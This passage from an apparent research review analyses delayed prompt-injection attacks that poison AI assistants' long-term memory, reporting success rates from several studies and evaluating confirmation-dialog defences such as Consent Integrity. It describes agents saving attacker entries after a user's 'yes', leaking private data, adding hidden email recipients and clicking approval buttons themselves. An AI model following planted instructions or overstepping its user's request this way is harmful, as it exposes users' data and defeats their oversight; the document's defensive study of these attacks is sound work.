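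Ye and colleagues found a larger effect with text that imitated a model's private reasoning. When an agent summarised a web page containing an ordinary injection, the injection succeeded 0–2% of the time against most models and 26% against one. Adding imitation reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%. In a separate test with harmful requests, imitation reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model rephrased the same arguments in a different style. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so the models apparently accepted the arguments because they resembled the models' own reasoning.

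Neither experiment involved a planted instruction in an assistant's visible reply, and changing an answer is a much smaller step than calling a tool. Rehberger's hypothesis about repetition therefore has only indirect support. A direct test would compare two conversations with the same document and the same "yes", where the agent had repeated the instruction in only one of them.

### The confused deputy

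The program around the model could refuse a write that the model wrongly requests. It usually doesn't, because it checks whether the agent may use the memory tool but not on whose behalf the agent is using it. Rehberger calls this a confused deputy, a term from a story about a much older kind of program.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so it had permission from the company to write to its own directory, which also contained the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the records.

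The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The company had granted the compiler that permission for another purpose, and the compiler used it to carry out the user's request. The operating system couldn't distinguish this from the intended use because it received only a file name and a request from an authorised program.

An agent with a memory tool is in a similar position. The user has allowed it to save things for the user's benefit, but the document supplies the entry, and the memory system receives a valid request from an authorised agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) similarly applies Hardy's term to agent frameworks.

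The analogy is imperfect because the agent must first decide which sentences in its context are requests, and it does so unreliably. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its user asked and could have handled the name correctly with a better permission system. The delay also makes it harder for anyone to see that the agent is acting for the wrong party. In an ordinary injection, the agent acts on a stranger's instruction when the user has only asked for a summary, but in the delayed attack, the user's most recent message really is a "yes".

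Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which combine a reference to a resource with the authority to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for a particular file, and could not hand over one for the billing records unless they already had it. By the same principle, approval for a memory write would have to authorize one specific entry, which a "yes" in a chat can't do because it doesn't identify an entry.

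### Asking for confirmation in the chat

Rehberger recommended that Google require the user's explicit confirmation before Gemini saves new memories, and before it makes any sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered the context. The easiest way to do this is to ask in the chat, for example, "Should I remember that you're a vegetarian?"

Asking before saving is better than saving without a question, because the user sees the action and its content and can refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the question restate what the user intended, tie the review to the exact action, and show the action's consequence. For a memory write, the question would include the text of the entry and a note that the agent will use it in later conversations.

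The model writes the question and interprets the answer, and an injection may influence both. The model could describe the entry inaccurately, add a second question, or treat an answer to something else as agreement. For example, "reply yes" in an agent's own chat fails Kodathala and colleagues' criterion for approval, because the agent displays the request and anyone who speaks in the channel can answer it.

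*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, describes an agent that asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In the delayed attack, the "yes" comes from someone entitled to give permission, but the agent applies it to a memory write that the user didn't mean to approve. Asking again prevents neither error if the agent interprets the second answer the same way as the first.

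An agent could make in-chat confirmation more robust by requiring the user to type what should be saved, such as "remember that I'm a vegetarian". The reply would then identify the entry without relying on an earlier question, and the program could save only what the user's message states. This would be tedious for frequent saves, and users may not tolerate it. For highly sensitive decisions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt, or putting fixed checks in the program's code around certain actions.

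### Google's changes and the SafeBreach tests

A less burdensome option is to let users keep saying "yes" but check that the reply fits the assistant's last question. The agent may call a tool only if that question proposed the action and the user accepted it. In the Einstein conversation, the last question was about Einstein, so a "yes" would not permit a memory write. A "no" or a "thanks" would not permit one either.

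Google may have introduced a check of this kind in 2025. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026), by the security company SafeBreach, follows up the calendar-invitation attacks, which SafeBreach describes as its own earlier research. The new tests mainly concerned Gemini's voice assistant and used injections in message notifications. The researchers first tried the plain delayed technique, with an instruction to open a window after the user said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused every time, but SafeBreach does not report the number of attempts.

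Gemini opened the window when the user explicitly asked it to, and when the user said "yes" after Gemini had explicitly asked about the window. SafeBreach inferred that a security check uses both the user's last message and Gemini's last output to determine whether the "yes" makes sense as permission. The observations support this, but they come from trial and error with a closed system. Training the model itself to be more careful about such replies could produce the same behaviour.

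If SafeBreach is right, the check adds a link between the user's reply and the action, the part of real approval most clearly missing from the Einstein conversation. But the check uses only the text of the conversation, and real approval also depends on what the user noticed and understood. The researchers found that actions, including a write to long-term memory, could still pass the check without the user's informed agreement.

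SafeBreach also reports that its earlier delayed attacks worked with all of Gemini's tools except the long-term features, such as saving memories and scheduling recurring actions. It suspected that Google checked those more strictly. Rehberger had used the plain technique to write to Gemini's memory in the autumn of 2024, so the two results seem to conflict, possibly because the conditions differed. Rehberger uploaded a document to Gemini Advanced, while SafeBreach's earlier work, from around the beginning of 2025, relied largely on calendar invitations. Google could also have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report in December 2024, although it initially rated the attack as low likelihood and low impact and left open whether the product team would fix it.

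The paper by Nassi and colleagues presents no memory attack, but SafeBreach's later account of the same research describes unsuccessful attempts at one. Without details, these attempts are weak evidence of how well Gemini's memory was protected at the time, but they do suggest that Rehberger's success did not carry over easily to other entry points.

SafeBreach reported its new findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the injections and delayed tool calls described in the research. A content classifier tries to recognise malicious text, so this mitigation does not depend on interpreting the user's "yes" correctly. SafeBreach does not report retesting the attacks itself.

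## How often the attack succeeds, and how much harm follows

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, their benchmark of memory poisoning, to measure how often delayed instructions work, which the demonstrations on real products can't show. They measured how often the attacker's entry reaches an agent's memory and, separately, how often that entry changes what the agent does in a later session.

### How MPBench works

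MPBench has 3,240 attack cases. In 600 of them, the planted text is a conditional command, to be carried out only if the user says yes, and in another 600 it is an explicit command to save something immediately. The remaining 2,040 cases cover the taxonomy's four other attack classes, such as repeating a false claim until the agent includes it in its summary of the session.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B generated the cases from templates. Each template set the attack class, the setting (for example email, calendar or web browsing) and the attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords or avoiding an authentication check. The model then wrote a user request, a document or message containing the planted text, the memory entry the attacker wants, and a question for the user to ask in a later session.

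Dash and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with the agents' default instructions and memory settings. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences in their results should come from the software around the model.

A conditional case takes two turns, and the user gives the trigger reply in the second. After the session, another language model acts as a judge and counts the write as successful if any entry in the agent's memory has the same meaning as the one the attacker wanted, even in different words. The agent then starts a new session with a question on a related subject, and the judge decides whether its answer or tool calls reflect the false entry.

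The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's entry reached memory:

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[Judge(e, tᵢ) = 1 for some entry e in Sᵢ′]

Here N is the number of cases, tᵢ is the entry the attacker wants in case i, and Sᵢ′ is the memory store after the session. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of successful writes that changed the agent's behaviour later:

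RSR = (1/N′) Σ 1[Judge(aᵢ, tᵢ) = 1]

N′ is the number of cases with a successful write, the sum runs over those cases only, and aᵢ is the agent's response in the later session. Despite its name, RSR measures the agent's behaviour. A case counts as a failure for the attacker if the agent retrieves the false entry but ignores it, or never retrieves it.

Since N′ = ASR × N, multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish. Both rates depend on the judge's decisions. Dash and colleagues compared these decisions with human annotations of a random sample and report that the two agreed, but don't give the sample size or the rate of agreement.

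### Conditional and immediate commands

The results for the two kinds of command are as follows. Dash and colleagues report ASR and RSR, and the last column multiplies them.

| Agent | Command | Entry written (ASR) | Later effect after a write (RSR) | Whole attack (ASR × RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Immediate | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw | Conditional | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% |
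| Hermes | Immediate | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Hermes | Conditional | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |

Conditional commands led to 3.7 times as many writes on OpenClaw and 1.8 times as many on Hermes. The whole attack also succeeded almost twice as often on Hermes. The Hermes percentages correspond to 456 writes in 600 conditional cases, 423 of which affected a later session.

On OpenClaw, the advantage almost disappears by the end of the attack. If each class had about 600 cases, the standard error of the difference between 9.4% and 8.1% would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is hard to work out because OpenClaw's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 600. Some cases may have failed to run, but Dash and colleagues don't explain the mismatch.

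They also don't explain why conditional commands led to so many more writes. They describe no same-turn restriction in either agent, so the delay probably didn't work by bypassing one. The user's "yes" may have made the write look authorised. But a conditional case also gives the agent a second turn with the planted text in its context, and so a second chance to save the entry. Wording may matter too, since the template for immediate commands used typical phrases for saving a memory, which may have been easier for the model to recognise as suspicious.

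MPBench can't distinguish between these explanations. Dash and colleagues generated the conditional and immediate cases as separate sets and do not describe them as matched pairs. A better comparison would use the same document and entry and change only whether the command waits for a reply. The paper also reports no control in which the user answers with something other than the trigger. ASR counts an entry whichever turn the agent saved it in, so a conditional attack counts as a success even if the agent ignored the condition and saved the entry in the first turn. The results are good evidence that agents often store entries from conditional commands, but weaker evidence that the user's "yes" causes them to do so.

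### Why the two agents differ

Averaged over all the attack classes that applied to each agent, the attack success rate was 66.67% on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save and its low threshold for condensing memory, 2,200 characters. Those features mostly affect inferred writes, where the model decides what is worth keeping. A conditional command specifies the entry to save, and for these attacks the agents' success rates differed by only about 8 percentage points, compared with 56 points for false facts that the attacker presents as ordinary information. OpenClaw's caution about what to save therefore seems to give little protection against a conditional command.

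The agents differ far more after the write. The gap in RSR is largest for conditional commands, at 79 points. Dash and colleagues say Hermes has the higher RSR because it loads its saved memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

The explanation convincingly accounts for the gap between the agents, but not for a difference within OpenClaw. Once saved, an entry from a conditional command changed later behaviour much less often than one from an immediate command (13.79% against 44.23%), although the agent retrieves both in the same way. Perhaps OpenClaw's search was less likely to find the entries from conditional commands. Or the comparison may be uneven, because so few immediate commands led to a saved entry. Those that did may have been the most forceful, and may have produced more forceful entries.

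OpenClaw's low RSR of 13.79% may not hold for other models either. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested OpenClaw with three other models. They planted commands to remember a rule immediately, such as a rule to add the attacker's account to any new calendar event. In later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak of private information in 75.8% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 30.8% with Qwen3-Max. The attacks and the later tasks differed from MPBench's, so the model may not be the only reason for the higher rates.

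### What the rates leave out

Dash and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: they tested only one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing they supplied the hostile text directly, with a warning not to trust it. In a real deployment, the agent would fetch the text with a tool.

This could bias the results in either direction. The warning should make the agent more careful, but text that arrives directly may be more persuasive than text the agent has to extract from a file. Huang and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored the attacker's rule 99.4% of the time from plain text, 67.2% from a PDF and 54.5% from an image. They suggest that the extra step of reading a file makes the agent more likely to treat its content as untrusted. But their plain text carried no label, so this isn't a direct test of MPBench's method.

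A larger gap is that MPBench had no human participants. The cases assume a user who gives the trigger reply, which a real user might not do. Let r be the share of real users who would give the reply. If the agent saves nothing without it, the rate for the whole conditional attack is:

r × ASR × RSR

Nobody appears to have measured r. It could be high when the agent asks a natural question after a short summary, and much lower if the agent repeats the planted instruction on screen, as Gemini did. An immediate command needs no reply, so it doesn't depend on r. The conditional attack would therefore succeed more often than the immediate one only if r were above about 52% on Hermes (36.8 divided by 70.5) or about 86% on OpenClaw. In practice, the delay may be less of an advantage than the ASR figures suggest, unless the agent blocks immediate writes.

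Both kinds of attack also require the user to give the agent a hostile document. MPBench starts after the user has done so, so even the 70.5% figure doesn't measure how many Hermes users are likely to end up with a false memory.

### What a stored entry can do

Several other studies from 2026 followed poisoned memory entries into later sessions in more detail. The attacks in these studies did not wait for the user's "yes" before writing to memory, so the results are evidence about the harm after a write, not about the delay.

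The attack's effect depends largely on whether the user returns to the subject of the entry. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured separately whether the system saved the memory, whether the system retrieved it in a new conversation and whether the model acted on it. Some memories concerned preferences and beliefs, such as favouring a brand, and others concerned actions, such as where to upload files.

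For preferences and beliefs, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases, depending on the model, when the later conversation was on a related subject, and in at most 1.0% when it was on an unrelated one. For actions, the range on related subjects was 3.0% to 66.0%. These figures come from a setup in which a separate model chose which memories to load. That model usually left out memories unrelated to the question, but Hermes would have loaded them.

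Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These are not typical success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, but they show that the problem isn't confined to test software.

The effect is weaker when researchers average over everything an agent does after the memory write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In each run, a tool's output contained one malicious instruction, and the agent then did a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. Four systems stored some version of the instruction in about 98% of runs or more, and the fifth did so in 61%. But the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 7.8–21.0%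 of the later tasks. Even when the system retrieved the instruction, the agent usually didn't follow it.

After Yang and colleagues used another model to refine the instructions for each memory system, the range rose to 9.3–46.3%. In a separate experiment, they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, so the false entry was stored among many true ones. The share of later tasks affected fell to 0–5.3%. Memora had the highest rate, 5.3% of tasks, but the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of its runs.

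Poisoned entries can also spread. If an agent follows a false instruction and then saves a record of what it did, the record may contain the instruction too. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, before they refined the instructions, 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text got at least some of it from entries the system had created or rewritten after the original write. A user who finds and deletes the first false entry might therefore leave others behind.

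The most serious outcome in these studies is the theft of private information. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant for *Trojan Hippo* and sent it a hostile email whose instruction ended up in the assistant's memory. The assistant was supposed to wait until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then email the user's message to the attacker. In their tax example, the message includes the user's employer, salary and rent.

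After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked in 80–100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. The lowest rate, 15%, was for GPT-5-mini with an explicit list of memories that the agent updates with a tool. This type is the most like the saved memories in consumer assistants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the information in 85% of tests with it.

These rates are high partly because of the study's design. A program repeatedly improved the hostile emails by testing them on a practice version of the assistant, and the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and memory system. Piet and colleagues also counted only the session in which the user raised the sensitive subject, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task. An entry that is irrelevant to most tasks can still do harm when that subject comes up. Each combination of model and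 memory type had only 20 test cases, so one case changes the result by 5 percentage points.

For the same reason, an entry that has had no effect so far may still cause harm later. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested whether models that had stored a rule to forward emails would later follow it. GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft. In a follow-up test of 20 runs, the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, and GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker's address every time. The tools were simulated and the follow-up test was small, but the results show how much a measured rate can depend on the later request. MPBench's RSR has the same weakness because it tests each stored entry with only one question.

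### The disagreement over severity

Google rated the attack on Gemini's memory as low in both likelihood and impact, for reasons Embrace The Red does not give. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant, since false information in memory could influence later conversations and decisions.

The likelihood of a successful attack can't be quantified without a measurement of r. It may be low, because the user has to open a hostile document, miss or misunderstand an odd sentence in the summary, and give one of the expected replies. Even then, Gemini's notice gives the user a chance to delete the entries. But none of the steps the attack requires is unusual, and Rehberger thought that getting a user to continue the conversation was probably not difficult.

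Google and Rehberger may not actually disagree about impact. Google rated the overall risk, while Rehberger described what could happen to one person. A problem that is small on average across millions of users can still do significant harm to someone whose assistant relies on a false entry about their finances.

The harm from an entry also depends on what the assistant can do with it. A false age in a chat assistant may only lead to strange answers. Storing the false exemption from two-factor authentication in an agent's memory doesn't change the login system's settings, but it becomes dangerous if the agent handles access requests itself or if a person follows its advice about who is exempt. The email assistant in the study by Piet and colleagues could send messages without asking, so a single entry was enough to leak private data.

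Google's rating seems reasonable for the silly entries in Rehberger's demonstration, but it would be too low for the same memory write in an agent that can send emails or move files. Companies have been adding such abilities to assistants that already have memory, so a vulnerability that was minor when reported can become serious even if the memory feature doesn't change.

### Attempts outside research

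In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a growing practice that it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them were freely available.

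This is good evidence that people outside research want to influence what assistants remember, but not that they use conditional commands. The hidden instruction is part of the prompt that opens the conversation, so it already appears to come from the user and doesn't need to wait for a "yes". The count also covers only attempts, and doesn't show how many assistants saved the entry or how many users received a biased recommendation.

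The evidence for the delayed technique comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts or test systems, and MITRE's catalogue rates it as "demonstrated". Piet and colleagues similarly describe earlier attacks on the memory of deployed assistants as largely proofs of concept that companies soon patched. This is only modestly reassuring, because real cases would be hard to recognise. The victim would find a false entry in memory, and the conversation that produced it would show the victim saying "yes" just before the entry was saved.

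## What a separate confirmation dialog must show

Embrace The Red recommends that Google require explicit confirmation before Gemini saves a memory. Asking the user another question may seem an odd defense, because the user in Rehberger's demonstration did say "yes" and the attack misused that answer.

The answer depends on the form of the confirmation, which Embrace The Red does not specify. If the user clicks a button in a separate dialog, there is no "yes" for the model to misinterpret, but the user still has to know what the button will save.

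### Four designs

Suppose a document has led the agent to ask to save the false entry from the earlier example, that the user has a 90-day exemption from two-factor authentication. The program could tell the user about this request in four ways.

| Design | What the user learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog with the agent's own description | That the agent has requested a save, and how it describes the entry | The description may leave out or misstate the important part |
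| Dialog with the exact entry | The text that will go into memory | The text may look plausible, and nothing connects it to the document |
| Dialog with the exact entry and its source | The text, and that it came from the document | The program may have the source wrong, or the user may trust the document |
| Notice with undo after the write | That the entry is in memory, and how to remove it | The user may miss the notice, or the agent may use the entry first |

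If the agent writes the dialog's description of the memory entry, it might describe a false exemption as a note about login policy. When the user presses Save, the exemption goes into memory with a more convincing record of approval than a "yes" in the chat would have left.

Kodathala and colleagues tested descriptions of this kind with emails, payments and other actions. In one case, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address without mentioning it. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the action when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when they saw a card that trusted software had produced from the action itself. Across 23 attack examples, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from cards. These figures don't measure how well people would do, but a person who sees only the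 description can't notice what it omits either.

A dialog that shows the exact entry suits memory well because many entries are about the user, who knows whether they are true. Almost anyone would notice a wrong age, for example. The dialog works less well for entries about other things, such as a supplier's new bank details, which the user may be unable to check on the spot.

The agent's explanation can also undo the benefit of showing the exact text. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks succeeded against this approver 54% of the time when the card included the agent's explanation beside the real action, and 5% when it did not. The researchers built this trust into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common it is, and the explanation barely affected the fifteen language models. Still, little is lost by leaving the explanation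 out of a memory dialog, since the entry is usually a readable sentence already.

In the delayed attack, the user most needs to know where a proposed memory came from. Someone who asked for a summary has a reason to refuse if they see that a claim about their own account came from the document. But a document can also be a good source, since people give assistants CVs and itineraries partly so that the assistant will remember what is in them.

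The source line is also only as reliable as the program's record of where the text came from, and the agent's claim can't replace that record. The card that Kodathala and colleagues designed shows the origin of a request and marks it as the agent's unverified claim. In one of their test scenarios, a compromised agent claimed that the user had asked for a memory write. The write succeeded under every approval design they compared, because the policy allowed such writes without prompting the user.

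### From "What You See Is What You Sign" to Consent Integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines Consent Integrity, the property that a trustworthy approval dialog must guarantee. The paper responds to Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack in which a compromised agent forges the description in its own approval dialog. According to Weng, the companies told about the attack considered it outside their threat models, which suggests that nobody had settled what an approval dialog should guarantee.

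The idea comes from digital signatures. A person who signs an electronic document looks at an image on a screen, while the software signs a file. An attacker who can make the two differ can obtain a signature on text the signer never saw. The requirement that the image and the file match is called "What You See Is What You Sign". Hardware wallets, small devices that store cryptocurrency keys, meet this requirement by showing the transaction on their own screen, so the display doesn't rely on the user's computer, which may be infected.

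Agents add two difficulties. The agent usually writes the dialog, and the attacker has compromised the agent. An agent's actions can also be hard to read, whereas a wallet only has to display something like an amount and a recipient. Weng's solution is a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each action and produces the dialog from that action.

Let A be an action and R(A) the mediator's display of it. Consent Integrity has four conditions:

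- Truthful rendering: the mediator computes R(A) from A itself and not from anything the agent wrote about A.
- Faithfulness: R(A) includes the facts about A that matter for security, such as where it sends data, even if the attacker has disguised them.
- Trusted path: the agent can neither alter the display nor answer it.
- Binding: no different action A′ runs under the user's approval of R(A).

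No program can work out what every possible action will do, so Weng relaxes the faithfulness condition. If the mediator can't classify an action, it must label the action as uninspectable or high-risk. The user may then see a warning with little explanation, but should never see a dangerous action presented as safe.

The trusted path matters because some agents can click buttons themselves. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on pages that led them to grant access the user's task did not mention. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, the agent granted access in all 30 attack runs. Ten of these used a consent page that asked the reader to review the details before approving. A confirmation page for memory would offer no more protection if the agent could open it and click Save.

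Binding also fails in existing software. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval steps in widely used toolkits for building agents. In four of the eight cases where they could measure binding, the action could change after the user approved it and before it ran.

### The four conditions applied to one memory write

Weng gives no example of a memory write, so the following application extends the definition and is untested as a defence. Suppose the user has read a summary of the login policy and answered "yes" to a question about it. The agent then follows the planted instruction and calls the memory tool.

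1. The program holds the request, and nothing reaches the store yet. The write is A = (o, e, s, u), where o is the operation (here, adding an entry), e is the text of the entry, s is the store and u is the user.
2. For truthful rendering, the program copies e from the request into a dialog. It does not ask the agent for a summary of e.
3. For faithfulness, the program shows the whole text, including any characters that would normally be invisible. It also shows whether the entry replaces an existing one, states that the agent will use it in later conversations, and names the source if it has a reliable record of one.
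4. For the trusted path, the dialog opens outside the chat with two buttons, Save and Don't save. The agent has no tool that can reach them. A message in the chat never counts as an answer, even if it is "yes", and closing the dialog means not saving.
5. For binding, the program computes h = H(o, e, s, u, n) before it opens the dialog. H is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, and n is a number that the program uses only once. If the user presses Save, the program records an approval for h.
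6. Just before writing, the program computes the hash again from the entry it is about to store. It writes the entry only if the result equals h and no earlier write has used n.

If the agent changed "90-day" to "permanent" after the approval, the second hash would differ from h and the program would refuse the write. It would also refuse a second write under the same approval, because the first write had used n. A simpler program could keep the copy of e from the first step and save that copy, so the agent could not submit a different text. Kodathala and colleagues use this approach for tool calls in their reference design.

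The delayed attack uses an approval that the user gave for something else. The dialog prevents this by not counting the chat reply as an answer and by showing the entry to a user who expected to hear more about the policy. The hash protects against an attacker who adapts to the dialog by getting a harmless entry approved and then substituting another. It doesn't stop the delayed attack, which normally has no need to change the entry after approval.

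The hash also doesn't verify that the entry is true. If the user approves a false entry, the program will store exactly that entry. If the memory system later merges or rewrites entries, the user will have approved only the original wording, so the program would have to leave approved entries unchanged or require new approval for each rewrite.

### Results from shell commands

Weng built a prototype for coding agents and tested it on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, so the results don't cover memory entries.

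The first test used 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, usually as uninspectable. It silently passed the other 10.0%, all of which used a program on its list of trusted tools.

The second test used 28,798 examples of normal commands from a public help collection. The prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the trusted list. Only 4.1% of the normal commands would have run without a prompt. A longer list would reduce needless prompts but let more abuses through. Weng regards this trade-off as the main finding and does not claim to have solved it.

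The prototype includes the software that analyses commands, the display and the hash check. The hash check refused all three substituted actions that Weng tried. But Weng assumed the trusted path rather than building it. The prototype also assumes total mediation, meaning that the agent can act only through the mediator. Truthful rendering and binding both depend on this, because a mediator can't display or check an action that bypasses it. The experiments involved no live commercial agents or human users.

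*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) presents a working browser for AI agents that shows the approval card outside the web page, refuses actions by default, and checks that each action still matches the approval when it runs. In its tests, a simulated person answers the cards.

Total mediation should be easier to achieve for memory than for a whole computer if the agent can reach the store only through one tool. But if the store is an ordinary file and the agent has another tool for editing files, it can change the memory without triggering the memory tool's dialog.

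### A readable entry with an unseen effect

A memory entry is usually a sentence or two in plain language, so the program can show it without the decoding a shell command may need. But the entry only has an effect when the agent retrieves it, and that effect depends on what the user is asking for at the time. Someone approving the email-forwarding rule from Leong's experiment would see its full text but not which later requests would trigger it.

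An exemption from a security check is plainly sensitive, but the effects of other memory entries are harder to guess. A preference for a hotel chain looks trivial, yet it could influence every trip the user books for years. Procedures are even harder to judge, because one step may be harmless in most tasks and damaging in a few.

The dialog can distinguish a fact about the user from a rule for the agent to follow, since a rule is more likely to cause actions. It might also list the tools that could act on the entry, such as email or payments. However, these additions would make the dialog longer and would still describe only possible effects, not the actual one. Weng likewise limits Consent Integrity to whether what the user sees is accurate, and leaves whether the user understands it to future research.

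### How carefully people read approval requests

Even an accurate dialog fails if the user presses Save without reading it. Habituation, the decline in response to a repeated stimulus, begins quickly. Research reviewed in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) found that brain activity in response to a security warning is already weaker the second time a person sees it. Attention recovers after a break, so habituation may be less of a problem for a dialog that appears rarely.

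Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, combined brain imaging and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment. Participants heeded permission warnings much less by the end, but the decline was substantially slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that people who get used to notifications unrelated to security also pay less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect. A memory dialog should therefore not resemble the small "memory updated" messages that users learn to ignore. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that highlight the most important text or briefly block the dangerous option. A memory dialog could highlight the entry and keep the Save button inactive for a moment.

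Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment described in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less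 to lose than real users.

People do better with plain descriptions and shorter sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 decided on each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40.3% of the time, even though each prompt described the action truthfully. One of the seven, a phone call to the airport, accounted for much of this, and most people probably saw it as helpful. Without it, the rate was 32%.

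A memory dialog seems closer to Yan's prompts than to a shell command, because the user reads a sentence rather than code. But Yan's agent was overeager, not controlled by an attacker, and an attacker would choose an entry that looks worth saving.

A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. If a dialog appears before every write and users refuse a share c of false entries, the success rate of the whole attack becomes:

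r × ASR × RSR × (1 − c)

For conditional commands on Hermes, ASR × RSR was 70.5%. If every user gave the trigger reply (r = 1), the attack would succeed 61% of the time at the refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment (c = 0.136) and 28% at the rate from Yan's (c = 0.597). Neither experiment involved memory entries, and the calculation assumes that users are as likely to notice harmful entries as ineffective ones. Still, the results suggest that a dialog could more than halve the risk or hardly reduce it, depending on how carefully people read.

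Letting users choose how often the program asks doesn't stop them from approving overreaching actions. In another of Yan's groups, 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about under these rules. Designers should therefore be wary of letting a program drop the dialog after a run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

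A second model could read the dialog in the user's place, and the fifteen models that Kodathala and colleagues tested did well with accurate cards. But the automated check described in Anthropic's earlier post missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. A "yes" just before a memory write is easy to misread in this way. The check also doesn't receive the agent's messages, so it would have the "yes" without the question that prompted it.

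### How many prompts a day

Users' attention to the dialog depends on how often it appears, which depends on how often agents save memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data donated by ChatGPT users and found 2,050 memory entries in 1,058 conversations totalling 22,971 turns. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request from the user.

That is w = 2,050 / 22,971, or about 0.089 writes per turn. It is an upper bound for these users, because the researchers included only conversations with at least one write. If a user has T turns a day and a policy requires a dialog for a share q of the writes, the number of dialogs a day is:

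T × w × q

The table compares three policies for a user with 30 turns a day and a heavy user with 200, assuming one dialog per entry. The 20% in the last row is an illustrative guess at how often the context contains outside text, such as a document or email.

| When the dialog appears | Share of writes (q) | 30 turns a day | 200 turns a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every write | 100% | 2.7 | 17.8 |
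| Before writes the user did not explicitly request | 96% | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Before writes with outside text in the context | 20% (assumed) | 0.5 | 3.6 |

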